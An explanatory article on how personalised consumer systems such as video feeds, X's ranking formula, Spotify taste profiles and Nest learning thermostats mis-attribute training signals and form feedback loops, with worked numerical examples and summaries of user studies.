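# Feedback loops and mis-attributed training signals in personalised consumer systems

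## How consumer systems learn from their users

A personalised system is a product that uses data about a person to change what it does for them. Examples include video feeds, streaming services, online shops, learning thermostats and chatbots. Most of their data comes from behaviour, such as finishing a clip or setting a temperature. Any recorded event that a system learns from is a training signal.

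Systems that learn from their users can go wrong in two ways that are easily confused. A signal is mis-attributed when the system credits it to a cause that did not produce it, such as the wrong member of a household, or a lasting taste when the person was only bored. A feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes the data from which it next learns, as can happen because people mostly react to whatever the system shows them. Either fault can occur without the other, and both arise from ordinary mechanisms that work well much of the time.

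### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a video app puts a cooking clip at the top of Maria's screen. Maria watches it to the end and scrolls past the next one. The app's servers log each event with the user, the video, its place on the screen and the seconds watched. Later, a training run reads millions of these records and adjusts a model until its predictions fit what people did. The adjusted model picks Maria's next clips, and the servers log her reactions to those too.

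De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the user's half of this cycle as two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

Here x is the user's internal state (tastes, opinions, mood), r is what the system recommends, and y is what the user does. In the first equation, tomorrow's state depends on today's state and today's recommendations. In the second, the user's action depends on the same two things. The platform logs y but never observes x, so it has to infer x from actions that its own recommendations partly shaped.

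### Explicit and implicit feedback

Some signals are explicit feedback, which users give the system deliberately, such as a star rating or a press on "not interested". The rest are implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the system records and interprets, such as watch time or a purchase.

Products rely on implicit data mainly because there is so much more of it. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) point out that a company gets implicit data just by observing users, whereas to get a rating it has to interrupt them and ask for effort. They also think implicit data may be the weaker evidence. For example, a purchase on Amazon looks like a strong vote for a product, yet many confirmed buyers later leave one or two stars. People buy a product before they use it and usually rate it afterwards, so a rating can carry information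 that the purchase could not.

The two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A person who deliberately presses "like" on a social network may be greeting a friend without thinking about the feed, and a reply is addressed to another person. The platform uses both as evidence about what to show next.

### From a log to a ranked list

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user. The oldest method based on behavioural data is to look for similar users. In an example that De Pasquale and colleagues adapt from earlier work, Peter likes three films. The system finds three other users who liked the same films and checks what else they liked. All three liked *Forrest Gump* and two liked *Pulp Fiction*, so the system recommends *Forrest Gump* first and *Pulp Fiction* second, without needing a description of either film.

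Later systems apply the same idea by representing users and items as points in a shared space. Matrix factorisation, used in many of the winning entries in the Netflix Prize (a contest in predicting film ratings that began in 2006), gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. To predict how well a user and an item match, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In an invented example with two numbers per list, the first runs from horror (negative) to romance (positive) and the second from comedy (negative) to drama (positive). If Alice is at (0.9, 0.5) and *Titanic* is at (0.8, 0.7), the score is 0.72 + 0.35 = 1.07. *Scary Movie*, at (−0.7, −0.8), scores −1.03. In practice nobody labels the dimensions, and training finds the positions that best reproduce the log.

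A large platform has far too many items to examine each one closely for each visit, so the work happens in two passes. The first pass picks candidates. The standard design today uses one neural network to place the user in a shared space and a second to place the items, then fetches the items that lie nearest. The second pass runs a slower and more exact model on the few that remain. For each candidate this model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, and the platform combines the predictions into one number:

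score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Training supplies the probabilities. People at the company set the weights.

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. A platform counts two actions, finishing a video (weight 1) and liking it (weight 2). For one user, the model predicts a 0.30 chance of finishing a calm video and a 0.10 chance of liking it. For an alarming video, the chances are 0.60 and 0.02.

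- Calm: 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.50
- Alarming: 1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.64

The alarming video ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the calm one. This order comes from the weights, and every probability from the model may be exactly right. The order would reverse if the weight for a like were above 3.75. It would also reverse, narrowly, if the platform added a weight of −10 for pressing "not interested" and the model put the chance of that at 0.005 for the calm video and 0.02 for the alarming one. The calm video would then score 0.45 and the alarming one 0.44.

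These feeds predict what people will engage with, "whether it's something you like, or that riles you" (Ammon News, *Amusing or addictive?*, 2026). Engagement is the measured amount of interaction with an item. Whether it also reveals what people prefer is disputed.

### The weights X has published

Most companies keep their ranking weights secret. X, formerly Twitter, is the main exception. It first published a ranking formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that the company had already changed the weights once since the release. In January 2026 X released code for a new system, whose final score it described as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. However, VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* reported that the company had removed the weights from the code.

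X published a larger release of its ranking and filtering code on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries TechCrunch's report, confirms that this release includes the parameters for weighting different signals. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026) has the fullest list. The viewing-time figure below comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the same code that counts about sixty separate predictions for every post.

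| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message (each) | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking through to the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
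| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Soon after the release, a claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct it. The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it already has. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If the average probability of a like is p, the like term adds 0.5p to the score, while the report term subtracts less than 0.234p. The report term therefore has less than half the effect of the like term, the smallest of the social rewards. The weight of 20 for copying a link also has less effect than its size suggests, because few people copy links.

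Viewing time, by contrast, has a tiny weight, but nearly everyone supplies it. Ten predicted seconds of viewing add 0.04 to a score, as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like. This comparison uses only the weights, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

Further rules then adjust the total. Each additional post by the same author keeps a smaller share of its score (62.5 per cent for the second, about 44 for the third, never below 25). Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75 per cent. Another step spreads out similar posts. The system can also lift one post with very little logged data to around fifteenth place in the feed, where it has some chance of collecting reactions, if the post has under 1,000 views and its author has under 1,000 followers.

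When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. A 2 per cent chance of a reply then adds 0.4 to the post's score instead of 0.1. Posts that the viewer will probably ignore gain very little, even when they come from friends.

Outsiders cannot check whether X's servers use the published weights, as several Slashdot commenters complained. The weights also go out of date quickly. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk announced two more changes to the recommendation algorithm on 20 October 2026, and describes them as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. The August weights are best read as one real setting of the formula on one date.

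### The same cycle in a thermostat and a chatbot

A learning thermostat goes through the cycle with far less data. Suppose it heats a house to 19 degrees at seven in the morning, and somebody turns the dial to 21. The device heats the house to 21 and stores the time and the new temperature. After enough similar changes, it adds 21 to the morning schedule, which is roughly how Google's Nest Learning Thermostat builds its programme. Engineers call the manual change an override. It is explicit feedback about the temperature the person wants now, but only implicit feedback about later mornings, because the person hasn't stated a preference for those. A motion sensor adds a second implicit signal. After a long enough period without movement, the device treats the house as empty and lets it cool. The thermostat has no candidates to rank, and a household might adjust the dial a few times a week,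 so each adjustment affects the schedule much more than any one swipe affects a feed.

Chatbots get most of their abilities from training on text and are later adjusted using people's ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these judgements. Its predictions serve as the reward signal, the score used in training to make the chatbot's model produce some outputs more often than others. OpenAI has used the thumbs in ChatGPT as one such signal. This explicit feedback seems to be better evidence than watch time, but it shares a weakness with the Amazon purchase, because people tend to rate an answer when they have just read it, before they have tried the recipe or sent the email.

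### Updating a profile and retraining a model

"The system has learned" can mean two things. The system may have changed its record of one person, such as a list of recent clicks, a heating schedule, or a saved note that the user is vegetarian. Or the company may have retrained the model that serves everyone.

If Alice spends a week watching horror comedies, the system might change her two numbers from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.1). This lowers her score for *Titanic* from 1.07 to 0.31 but doesn't change anyone else's recommendations. Retraining can also change the film's own numbers, which changes its score for every user, including those who were inactive that week.

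X's feed adapts to a viewer through both recent behaviour and training, at different speeds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the system represents a viewer by combining recent interactions with a longer-lasting set of learned numbers for that user. Recent interactions directly affect which candidate posts the system chooses, so a change of habits can show up quickly. It may not show up at once, because the system keeps a pool of scored posts for three minutes, and someone who refreshes within that time may get much the same feed. Training sets the learned numbers and the model's general estimates of which posts lead to which actions, so one person's reaction can affect what strangers see. According to Antipov's summary of comments in X's code, a report mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave like the person who made it.

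The other two products differ more in whom a user's feedback affects. Turning a thermostat's dial ordinarily changes the schedule of one house. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer may do nothing for the person who pressed it, because their next answer comes from the same model. But when it is pooled with many others in a later training run, it can change how the chatbot answers everybody.

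## What makes a training signal mis-attributed

When Maria finishes a cooking clip, the video app counts this as a sign that she likes cooking. But the clip may have played to the end because she fell asleep, or because her flatmate had the phone. In either case the signal is mis-attributed, because something other than a liking for cooking caused it. A simple test is to ask how likely the signal would have been without the credited cause. If Maria would probably have finished the clip with no interest in cooking, finishing it is weak evidence of interest, and a system that treats it as strong evidence is mis-attributing the signal.

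Credit can go astray in five ways:

- Wrong person: somebody else in the household watched the video.
- Wrong motive: the user watched out of worry, and the system recorded a liking.
- Wrong occasion: the behaviour belonged to one evening, such as a guest's visit, and the system stored it as a habit.
- Wrong cause: the user clicked the item because the system had shown it first.
- Wrong feature: a user approved of a chatbot's answer because it was correct, and training also rewarded the goblin metaphor that happened to be in it.

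One event can fit several of these descriptions. A mis-attributed signal can also hide a preference, as when a phone call interrupts Maria halfway through a clip she likes and the app counts her early exit as dislike.

### One finished video in numbers

Suppose that 10 per cent of users are interested in some topic, and that interested users finish a video about it 60 per cent of the time. The system assumes that uninterested users finish it 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 users, 100 are interested and 60 of those finish. Another 900 are uninterested and 90 of those finish. So 60 of the 150 finishers are interested, and one finished video raises the system's estimate for a user from 10 per cent to 40. In symbols, with I for interest and F for a finished video, this is Bayes' rule:

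P(I | F) = P(F | I) P(I) / [P(F | I) P(I) + P(F | not I) P(not I)] = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.40

Suppose instead that uninterested users really finish 40 per cent of the time, because the topic worries some of them and others have lent somebody the phone. Then 360 of the 900 finish, and only 60 of the 420 people who finish, or 14 per cent, are interested. The log entry is identical in both cases. The share falls from 40 to 14 per cent entirely because uninterested users finish more often, and the platform can't calculate how often they finish from its log, because the log doesn't record interest.

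The finished video is real evidence, because fourteen per cent is more than ten, but the system gives it far too much weight.

Collecting more data makes this mistake worse. Take an uninterested person who finishes 40 per cent of the clips on the topic, and treat each clip as separate evidence:

| Clips shown | Clips finished | System's estimate of interest | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 14% |
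| 10 | 4 | 53% | 5% |
| 20 | 8 | 92% | 2% |

The system multiplies the odds of interest by 6 for every finished clip, when it should multiply them by 1.5. It lowers them for each abandoned clip, but not by enough to compensate. After 20 clips, it assigns a probability close to 1 to an interest the person doesn't have.

### Causes that a company recorded and then ignored

Sometimes the missing cause is in the company's own data. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens at firms like the advertising company Criteo, where they work. In an invented example based on the paper's, a shop chooses adverts for one day by the customer's age and whether the customer has a baby. Parents see adverts for nappies and often click. The engineers then drop the baby field because it is too much trouble, and train the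 next model on that day's log using age alone. In the log, thirty-year-olds click on nappy adverts at a high rate, but only because the old system had picked out the parents among them. The new model attributes the clicks to age and shows nappy adverts to thirty-year-olds in general.

In a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the click rate dropped on the day such a model went live and recovered the next day, once the model had a fresh log to learn from. When two versions of the system ran side by side and trained on a common log, the click rate stayed lower throughout the test. The simulation shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how much a real company would lose. The word "pervasive" in the paper's title is based on how common the engineering habits are.

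### Noise, skew, bad targets and poisoning

Random noise is error with no consistent direction, such as accidentally tapping the wrong video. These accidents are spread across many items, so more data reduces their effect. The worried viewers in the example push the estimate in the same direction every time, so more data doesn't correct the error.

Skewed feedback is data in which some items or people are over-represented because of how the company gathered it. If the app shows Maria only cooking, it will log many reactions to cooking and none to gardening. The company may still interpret each reaction correctly.

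A badly chosen target is also different from a mis-attributed signal. In the earlier example, the alarming video outranked the calm one even though every predicted probability was right. A platform that aims to maximise finished videos and predicts them accurately has made no error about causes, however poor the goal. It makes that error when it treats finishing a video as proof that the viewer liked it.

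Poisoning means planting false signals on purpose, as a seller does with fake accounts that "view" two products together. The attacker wants the system to mis-attribute these signals to genuine interest. Accidental mis-attribution can be harder to clean up. Jing, Lian and Wang (2025), in *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts*, point out that when a father watches science fiction and a son watches cartoons on one account, both records are true. The only error is the conclusion that one person likes both, so there is no fake entry to delete.

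### Shared accounts and devices

Standard recommendation methods assume that each account is one person, as Verstrepen and Goethals (2015) observe in *Top-N Recommendation for Shared Accounts*. Many families share a single shopping account, which breaks this assumption. Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!*, cite a survey of 5,721 people in Britain and the United States, of whom 65 per cent shared a Netflix account.

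Sharing an account can hide its users' preferences. In the two-number lists from the previous section, Alice is at (0.9, 0.5), which gives *Titanic* a score of 1.07. Suppose her brother Ben is at (−0.8, −0.6), which gives *Scary Movie* a score of 1.04. If they share an account and watch equally often, training might place the account halfway between them, at (0.05, −0.05). Both films then score 0.005, so the account appears to have no strong preference even though both siblings do. If Ben watches more, the account moves towards him and Alice's recommendations get even worse.

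Devices in shared rooms cause the same problem. Butler (2022), in *Recommendations for all of us*, describes a kitchen speaker tied to one parent's music account. The children used it, and Disney musicals and Minecraft fan songs turned up in the parent's playlists. On Amazon, the person who does the household's shopping gets recommendations for everybody, while the person who wanted the item may never see the related suggestions.

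Household profiles, the obvious remedy, separate people only to the extent that each person uses their own. Netflix asks who is watching before anything plays, but a family watching together has to choose one profile, and Butler expects a babysitter to pick one more or less at random. Song and colleagues also mention earlier research in which families found changing profiles on a shared computer slow and tiring.

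### Guessing who is watching

Most research on the problem tries to solve it without the household's help. According to the review in *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019), the usual approach is to identify the users behind an account and then make recommendations to each of them.

Ratings alone can reveal that several people share an account. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) models a shared account as a mixture of taste patterns and tests whether a single pattern would explain the ratings well enough. On data that included known shared accounts, the test could flag about 70 per cent of them, but 40 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to single users. Among 54,000 Netflix users who had each rated more than 500 films, it identified 4,072 accounts with high confidence as shared.

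Time of day can also indicate who is using a shared account. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *User identification within a shared account*, split internet-television accounts by when people watched, and report recommendations three to eight times better than those of a traditional method that looks for similar users. The method depends on people keeping different hours, and Jing and colleagues object that they don't always do so. Guesses about who is watching are also hard to check, because few systems record it. *Who's Watching TV?* partly gets around this problem by learning viewing patterns from people who live alone, since the viewer is known. It then uses those patterns to estimate how likely each member of a larger household is to be watching a given programme.

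The best evidence from a live product comes from *MODEM* (2024), which splits a device's history into sessions and tries to separate the users behind them. On tablets and televisions running the Chinese video app Kuaishou, it raised watch time by 0.55 per cent, a small gain. Watch time can rise for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that the app showed each viewer the right videos.

### Effects on people who share nothing

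Jing and colleagues asked whether shared accounts also harm users who have an account to themselves. They trained the same model twice on each of three public datasets, two of shopping and one of short videos. Every account belonged to one person in the first version, while half of the accounts in the second artificially combined two people's data. They tested both versions on the same users with their own accounts.

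| Dataset | Held-out items found in the top ten, no sharing | With sharing | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.69% | 1.68% | 38% |
| Beauty products | 7.95% | 6.40% | 20% |
| Short videos | 3.71% | 3.19% | 14% |

Shared accounts can also worsen recommendations for people who don't share one. When enough fathers and sons share accounts, training moves cartoons closer to science fiction, so the system recommends *Tom & Jerry* to a man who lives alone and likes *Interstellar*. Adding information about what the items look like and how sellers describe them repaired most or all of the loss, since a picture of a cartoon doesn't resemble a picture of a spaceship. The researchers built the mixed accounts to create strong false links between chosen pairs of items, so the effects may be smaller in real households, which may share less or have more similar tastes.

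### TiVo owners fight back

In 2002 the TiVo recorder was one of the first consumer devices to act on such guesses in people's homes. It recorded programmes that its software predicted its owners would like, as well as those they requested. The Wall Street Journal's *If TiVo Thinks You Are Gay, Here's How to Set It Straight* (2002) collected stories from owners who disagreed with the predictions.

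Basil Iwanyk, a film executive, noticed that his TiVo kept recording programmes with gay themes and tried to correct it by recording war films. "The problem was, I overcompensated," he told the paper. The TiVo then began recording documentaries about Joseph Goebbels and Adolf Eichmann. Lukas Karlsson gave a thumbs-down to every religious programme in the listings and then got films about murders. David Cohen rejected everything Korean, and the next day TiVo recorded the Chinese news.

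We can't tell from these stories why the first guesses were wrong, or whether they were based on a mis-attributed signal. The corrections are clearer, since Iwanyk recorded war films to change the machine's behaviour and the software treated the recordings as evidence that he liked the subject. He deliberately led it to infer the wrong motive, which is a mild form of poisoning his own profile. TiVo owners could also correct the machine more directly, by giving an unwanted programme three thumbs down or telling it to skip whole channels, but as Karlsson and Cohen found, rejecting programmes could bring surprises too. The Journal obviously picked its cases for comedy, and it also found satisfied customers. One couple tried to fool their TiVo with "redneck" programmes, but it correctly kept recording gay ones.

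### Spotify's exclusion control

Twenty years later, Spotify gave listeners a more direct way to object. In *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), Spotify admits that its systems had treated everything a listener streamed as "representative" of that person's taste. The assumption failed when people used music for a purpose such as sleep, played it for somebody else, or shared an account. The engineer who started the project found that sleep music made up more than 30 per cent of his listening. His weekly recommendations were full of quiet piano, though by day he played funk and West African music.

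Since February 2023, listeners have been able to exclude a playlist from their taste profile, Spotify's name for its interpretation of what someone likes. Spotify extended the control to single tracks on 1 October 2025, according to Vice's *Spotify now lets you exclude songs from taste profile* (2025). The control applies to past plays as well as future ones. Otherwise, a year of nightly white noise would have kept shaping recommendations for months. Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile* warns that songs on an excluded playlist still count when the listener plays them from somewhere else. A change takes up to 48 hours, and some recommendations may not reflect it until the following week.

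By October 2023 more than 20 million people had used the button. Spotify reports that they were playing about 4 per cent more recommended music than before, and nearly 10 per cent more music overall. But these people chose to press the button, and may have been growing more interested in the service anyway. An earlier randomised test also found that users of the feature played more recommended music, though Spotify doesn't say how much more.

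To use the button, the listener has to notice the problem and find the menu. In 2026 Spotify added ways to separate people instead of songs. In July, SoundGuys' *Spotify can finally keep your Wrapped safe from Baby Shark* (2026) reported free accounts for children under 13. In September Spotify added a switch that removes children's and family listening from a person's recommendations, according to The News International's *Spotify’s new fix stops your kids from wrecking your recommendations* (2026). Neither change helped everyone in time for Wrapped, Spotify's annual summary of each user's listening. In December, Sharma (2026) warned readers in *Your Spotify Wrapped 2026 is now out* that it might not feel very personal if a toddler had used the account all year, as had happened to Sharma.

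### When a recommendation reveals someone's behaviour

On a shared screen, accurate suggestions can do more harm than the embarrassment that wrong ones can cause. If one partner reads about divorce lawyers or pregnancy on the family tablet, the other may find out from the suggestions that follow, before the first is ready to tell them. This happens because the system attributes the reading to the whole household and shows the resulting suggestions to everyone in it.

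In a real case reported by the Journal, the television writer Mike Binder recorded the Playboy Channel to offset what he thought TiVo had wrongly inferred about him. His wife found the recordings and was not amused by his explanation that he was "just counterprogramming". Separate profiles offer limited protection here, since Song and colleagues note that anyone with the login for a shared streaming account can open the other profiles.

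People behave differently when they expect others to see what they do, which makes their behaviour worse evidence of what they want. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, a study of shared chatbot accounts based on a survey of 245 users and 36 interviews, found that users subtly adjusted their behaviour for this reason. Guessing more accurately who is using a shared account also reduces privacy, because it shows the company who lives in the house. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* raises the possibility that some people share accounts partly, if unconsciously, to avoid revealing this.

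### Gifts, children's songs and moods

Ray Everett-Church, another of the Journal's interviewees, bought a baby book for a pregnant friend, and Amazon recommended parenting books to him for weeks. Amazon recorded the purchase accurately but wrongly inferred that he had a continuing need of his own, which makes this a case of wrong motive. A grandmother who buys toys every December is harder to classify. If the shop concludes that she likes toys, it has the cause wrong, but its December suggestions will suit her well. Her purchases are still mis-attributed under the definition, and the suggestions will stop suiting her when the grandchild grows up.

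A parent who plays a child's favourite song has chosen it, so in one sense the play belongs on the parent's account. Whether it misleads the system depends on how the system uses it. The play is excellent evidence that someone will ask for the same song tomorrow morning, but it is close to worthless as a guide to new music for the parent, unless the parent likes the song too. Spotify's engineers ended up making this distinction. Excluded plays generally stay in lists such as Recently Played, which are records of listening, but are left out of Discover Weekly, which is based on an interpretation of that listening. If the child pressed play, the system has also attributed the choice to the wrong person.

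The engineer with the sleep music is the reverse case, because the listener and the liking were both genuine. The system got only the occasion wrong, treating a night-time taste as one that held all day. In the log alone, one person with two moods can look just like two people with one mood each, which may be why so many single users failed the test in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*. The difference hardly matters for choosing the next song, since separating evening from morning works for both households. *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour* (2025) counts viewing patterns, each of which may belong to one person or several. It suggests that broadcasters could use the counts for recommendations and targeted advertising. An advertiser who treats each pattern as a separate person will sometimes pay to reach two people in a home where only one lives.

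## Thermostats that take an exception for a habit

The Spotify engineer's sleep music was a real habit, confined to one part of the day. A thermostat can instead treat a temporary change as a habit, adding it to the weekly schedule when someone adjusted the temperature for a reason that lasts only a few days. Researchers have studied this error most closely on the Nest Learning Thermostat.

The Nest went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the country to use machine learning. Owners of ordinary models had to enter a schedule themselves, and many never did, or left the device holding one temperature. Nest Labs, now part of Google, designed its thermostat to build the schedule from how people adjusted the dial.

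### From dial turns to a weekly schedule

A support page for the third generation and earlier models, Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, describes the process. On the first day the thermostat holds whatever temperature somebody sets until somebody changes it, and adds the choice to the schedule. It builds separate schedules for heating and cooling. For about a week it is sensitive to each change. After that it learns only from at least two similar changes, and the days on which they fall determine how widely it applies them:

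| Two similar changes on | Days that the thermostat changes |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

One unusual evening usually has no effect because the thermostat requires two changes, but a weekend visit still can. If a guest arrives on Friday and the host turns the heating down on Friday and Saturday evenings, the last row applies, and the house will be cooler every evening after the guest has gone. A single evening may be enough during the first week, and again during the week after the first switch from heating to cooling.

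Nest redesigned its learning software in 2014. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), a white paper on the new version, describes how the software treats every interaction as evidence of the temperature the user prefers at that time on that day of the week. The software also uses the room temperature, whether anybody is home, and the absence of interaction, which it takes as a sign of satisfaction. None of these inputs shows why somebody turned the dial.

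In early trials, Nest Labs tried to save energy by lowering the temperature to a value the owner had never set, and owners disliked the result. The company concluded that the schedule should contain only temperatures the customer had selected. But this means that the schedule consists entirely of past adjustments, including any that people made for a guest.

### Motion as evidence of absence

On the first Nest, a feature called Auto-Away switched to an economical temperature after about two hours without movement. But the motion sensor is in the wall unit and has a limited range, so Auto-Away can wrongly attribute the lack of movement to an empty house when somebody is working quietly in another room.

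According to Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist*, more recent Nest software can also use the location of household members' phones and motion or sound detected by other Nest devices. The phone reports only whether it has crossed a wide boundary around the home, so a visit to the neighbours may not count as leaving. A ten-day history shows each switch between "home" and "away", with some of the reasons, so a household can check which signal caused a mistaken switch, which owners of the first model mostly had to guess.

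### Nineteen households with the first Nest

*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), by Yang and Newman, is the founding study of how people live with the device. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, the main user also kept a three-week diary of comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it. The researchers compared the diaries with weekly screenshots of the schedule and of the hours the heating or cooling had run.

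One man told researchers in February that his Nest seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family had turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. "Once you turn it down, then it learns that," he said, and the thermostat treated the lower temperature as a daily preference. The family had made the change only because of her visit, so it was poor evidence of a routine. He knew what the thermostat had got wrong but told the researchers, "I can't train it to make different assumptions."

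Another participant had nearly the opposite complaint, calling the device "arrogant" because it would change the temperature back after somebody had deliberately set it for the evening. Making the Nest slower to learn might have helped the first household but would hardly have satisfied the second.

A third man adjusted his new thermostat constantly in the first week, "because it was fun to do", and the schedule it produced was "all over the map". This is a case of wrong motive, because he was playing with the device during the week when it was most sensitive. He erased everything and limited himself to about three adjustments a day. Later he deleted some temporary changes that the Nest had stored, found that it had stopped learning, and assumed this was his fault. A fourth participant wrote the schedule by hand because he didn't want the device to learn from his family, who he thought set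 the temperature too high or too low.

Nine participants reported that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight thought the learning worked badly. Many of the nine had regular hours or kept the temperature steady, so the device had fewer exceptions to mistake for habits. They also didn't mind correcting the schedule by hand, which the Nest's app made fairly easy.

Auto-Away caused a separate problem. One diarist, working at home, noticed the room getting warm and found that the thermostat had let it reach about 27 °C. He set it back to 23 °C and turned Auto-Away off. Even so, he walked past the device once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

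For another man, Auto-Away came on too rarely. In the first weeks it had switched on while his family was at home, and they had pressed the device each time to show they were there. "I think we may have done that too much," he said, suspecting that their corrections had trained it to stop. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a poor place for detecting movement. That explanation is a little odd, since a sensor that misses people should trigger Auto-Away more often, unless the software stops relying on a sensor that proves unreliable. The Nest didn't explain its behaviour, so he couldn't easily test either idea.

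Four of the ten diary households sometimes wasted energy because Auto-Away failed to come on while they were out. In one of them, it had not worked for several days during the hottest week. This waste came from errors in detecting absence, so it doesn't show how often the device learned a false routine.

The study can't establish that rate. Eighteen of the 19 main users were men, and the participants were mostly affluent and skilled with technology. The researchers found some of them through their public posts about the Nest, which may have favoured people with strong opinions. Eight of the ten diary households had owned the device for less than three weeks when they began, so their diaries cover the period when it was changing fastest. The interviews show that the errors happened in real homes and that people found them hard to correct.

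### Silence read as consent

A simple rule shows how an exception can last. It is an invented illustration and not Nest's algorithm. Suppose a thermostat moves its scheduled evening temperature 30 per cent of the way towards each new setting. The schedule starts at 21 °C, and for three evenings the hosts turn the dial to 18 for a guest who feels hot:

- After the first evening: 21 − 0.3 × 3 = 20.1
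- After the second: 20.1 − 0.3 × 2.1 = 19.47
- After the third: 19.47 − 0.3 × 1.47 = 19.03

In general, after n such evenings the schedule stands at 18 + 3 × 0.7ⁿ.

After the guest leaves, the residents come home to a house at 19 °C. If they turn the dial to 21 every evening, the schedule takes six evenings to return to within a quarter of a degree of its original temperature, twice as long as the visit lasted. If they put on jumpers instead, the device receives no new settings and the schedule stays at 19.

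Counting silence as satisfaction makes this worse, because every evening that nobody touches the dial then reinforces the device's mistake. Suppose it has stored twenty such evenings as preferences for 19 °C and gives every evening equal weight. When somebody finally turns the dial to 21 °C, the average rises by only about 0.1 degrees. People put on jumpers in response to a temperature the device had chosen, and the device mistook their silence for satisfaction, which started a feedback loop.

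Nest Labs knew that a learned schedule affects the data, so for its simulations it used records from thermostats whose owners had switched off Auto-Schedule soon after installation. It reasoned that these owners' dial turns were better evidence of what people wanted because they weren't reactions to a schedule the device had learned. This precaution was sensible for a simulation, but a thermostat in normal use has to learn from people who are living with its schedule.

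The company also judged the redesign partly by how seldom people adjusted their thermostats. It told all the participants in a six-week summer trial that they were getting a new version, but gave it to only half of them. Those with the new version made 8 per cent fewer temperature adjustments (30.7 against 33.3) and 31 per cent fewer changes to the schedule itself (1.16 against 1.69). Nest Labs took this as proof of a better fit. It is some evidence, because people in both groups had the same opportunity to lose interest in the dial. In a less decisive survey afterwards, 46 per cent of those with the new version preferred it to the old one, but so did 36 per cent of those who had unknowingly kept the old one. The white paper doesn't give the number of households.

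A study of another brand suggests that people leave thermostats alone for many reasons. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed records from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025, though they didn't test schedule learning. In 63.4 per cent of the homes, people used only the three factory schedules, Home, Sleep and Away, with little difference in temperature between them. The settings in this group didn't drift over the years, and didn't visibly change even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home all day.

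These households may be silent for reasons other than satisfaction. Méndez and colleagues suggest that setting up a schedule takes effort, that the interface may be confusing, and that people experience nothing that would show them another setting would suit them better. The records can't show which explanation is right. The sample also leans towards newer, larger and richer homes, and the researchers favoured devices with long records, so the share could differ elsewhere.

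### What happened to energy bills

Nest's own figures show energy savings, whereas a thermostat that often stored the wrong temperatures might raise energy bills. In the 2014 simulations, the redesigned software cut heating by 19.5 per cent and cooling by 23.1 per cent compared with a thermostat that held each user's 90th-percentile temperature all day and night. In winter, that baseline means a house almost as warm at four in the morning as at its warmest. Anyone who already turned the heating down at bedtime would save less.

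By 2019 Nest's website advertised savings of 10 to 12 per cent on heating and 15 per cent on cooling. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) traces these numbers to an internal study of early adopters who had chosen to buy a Nest. The study compared their bills with those of other households in the same energy-monitoring programme. The buyers may have been about to cut their energy use anyway.

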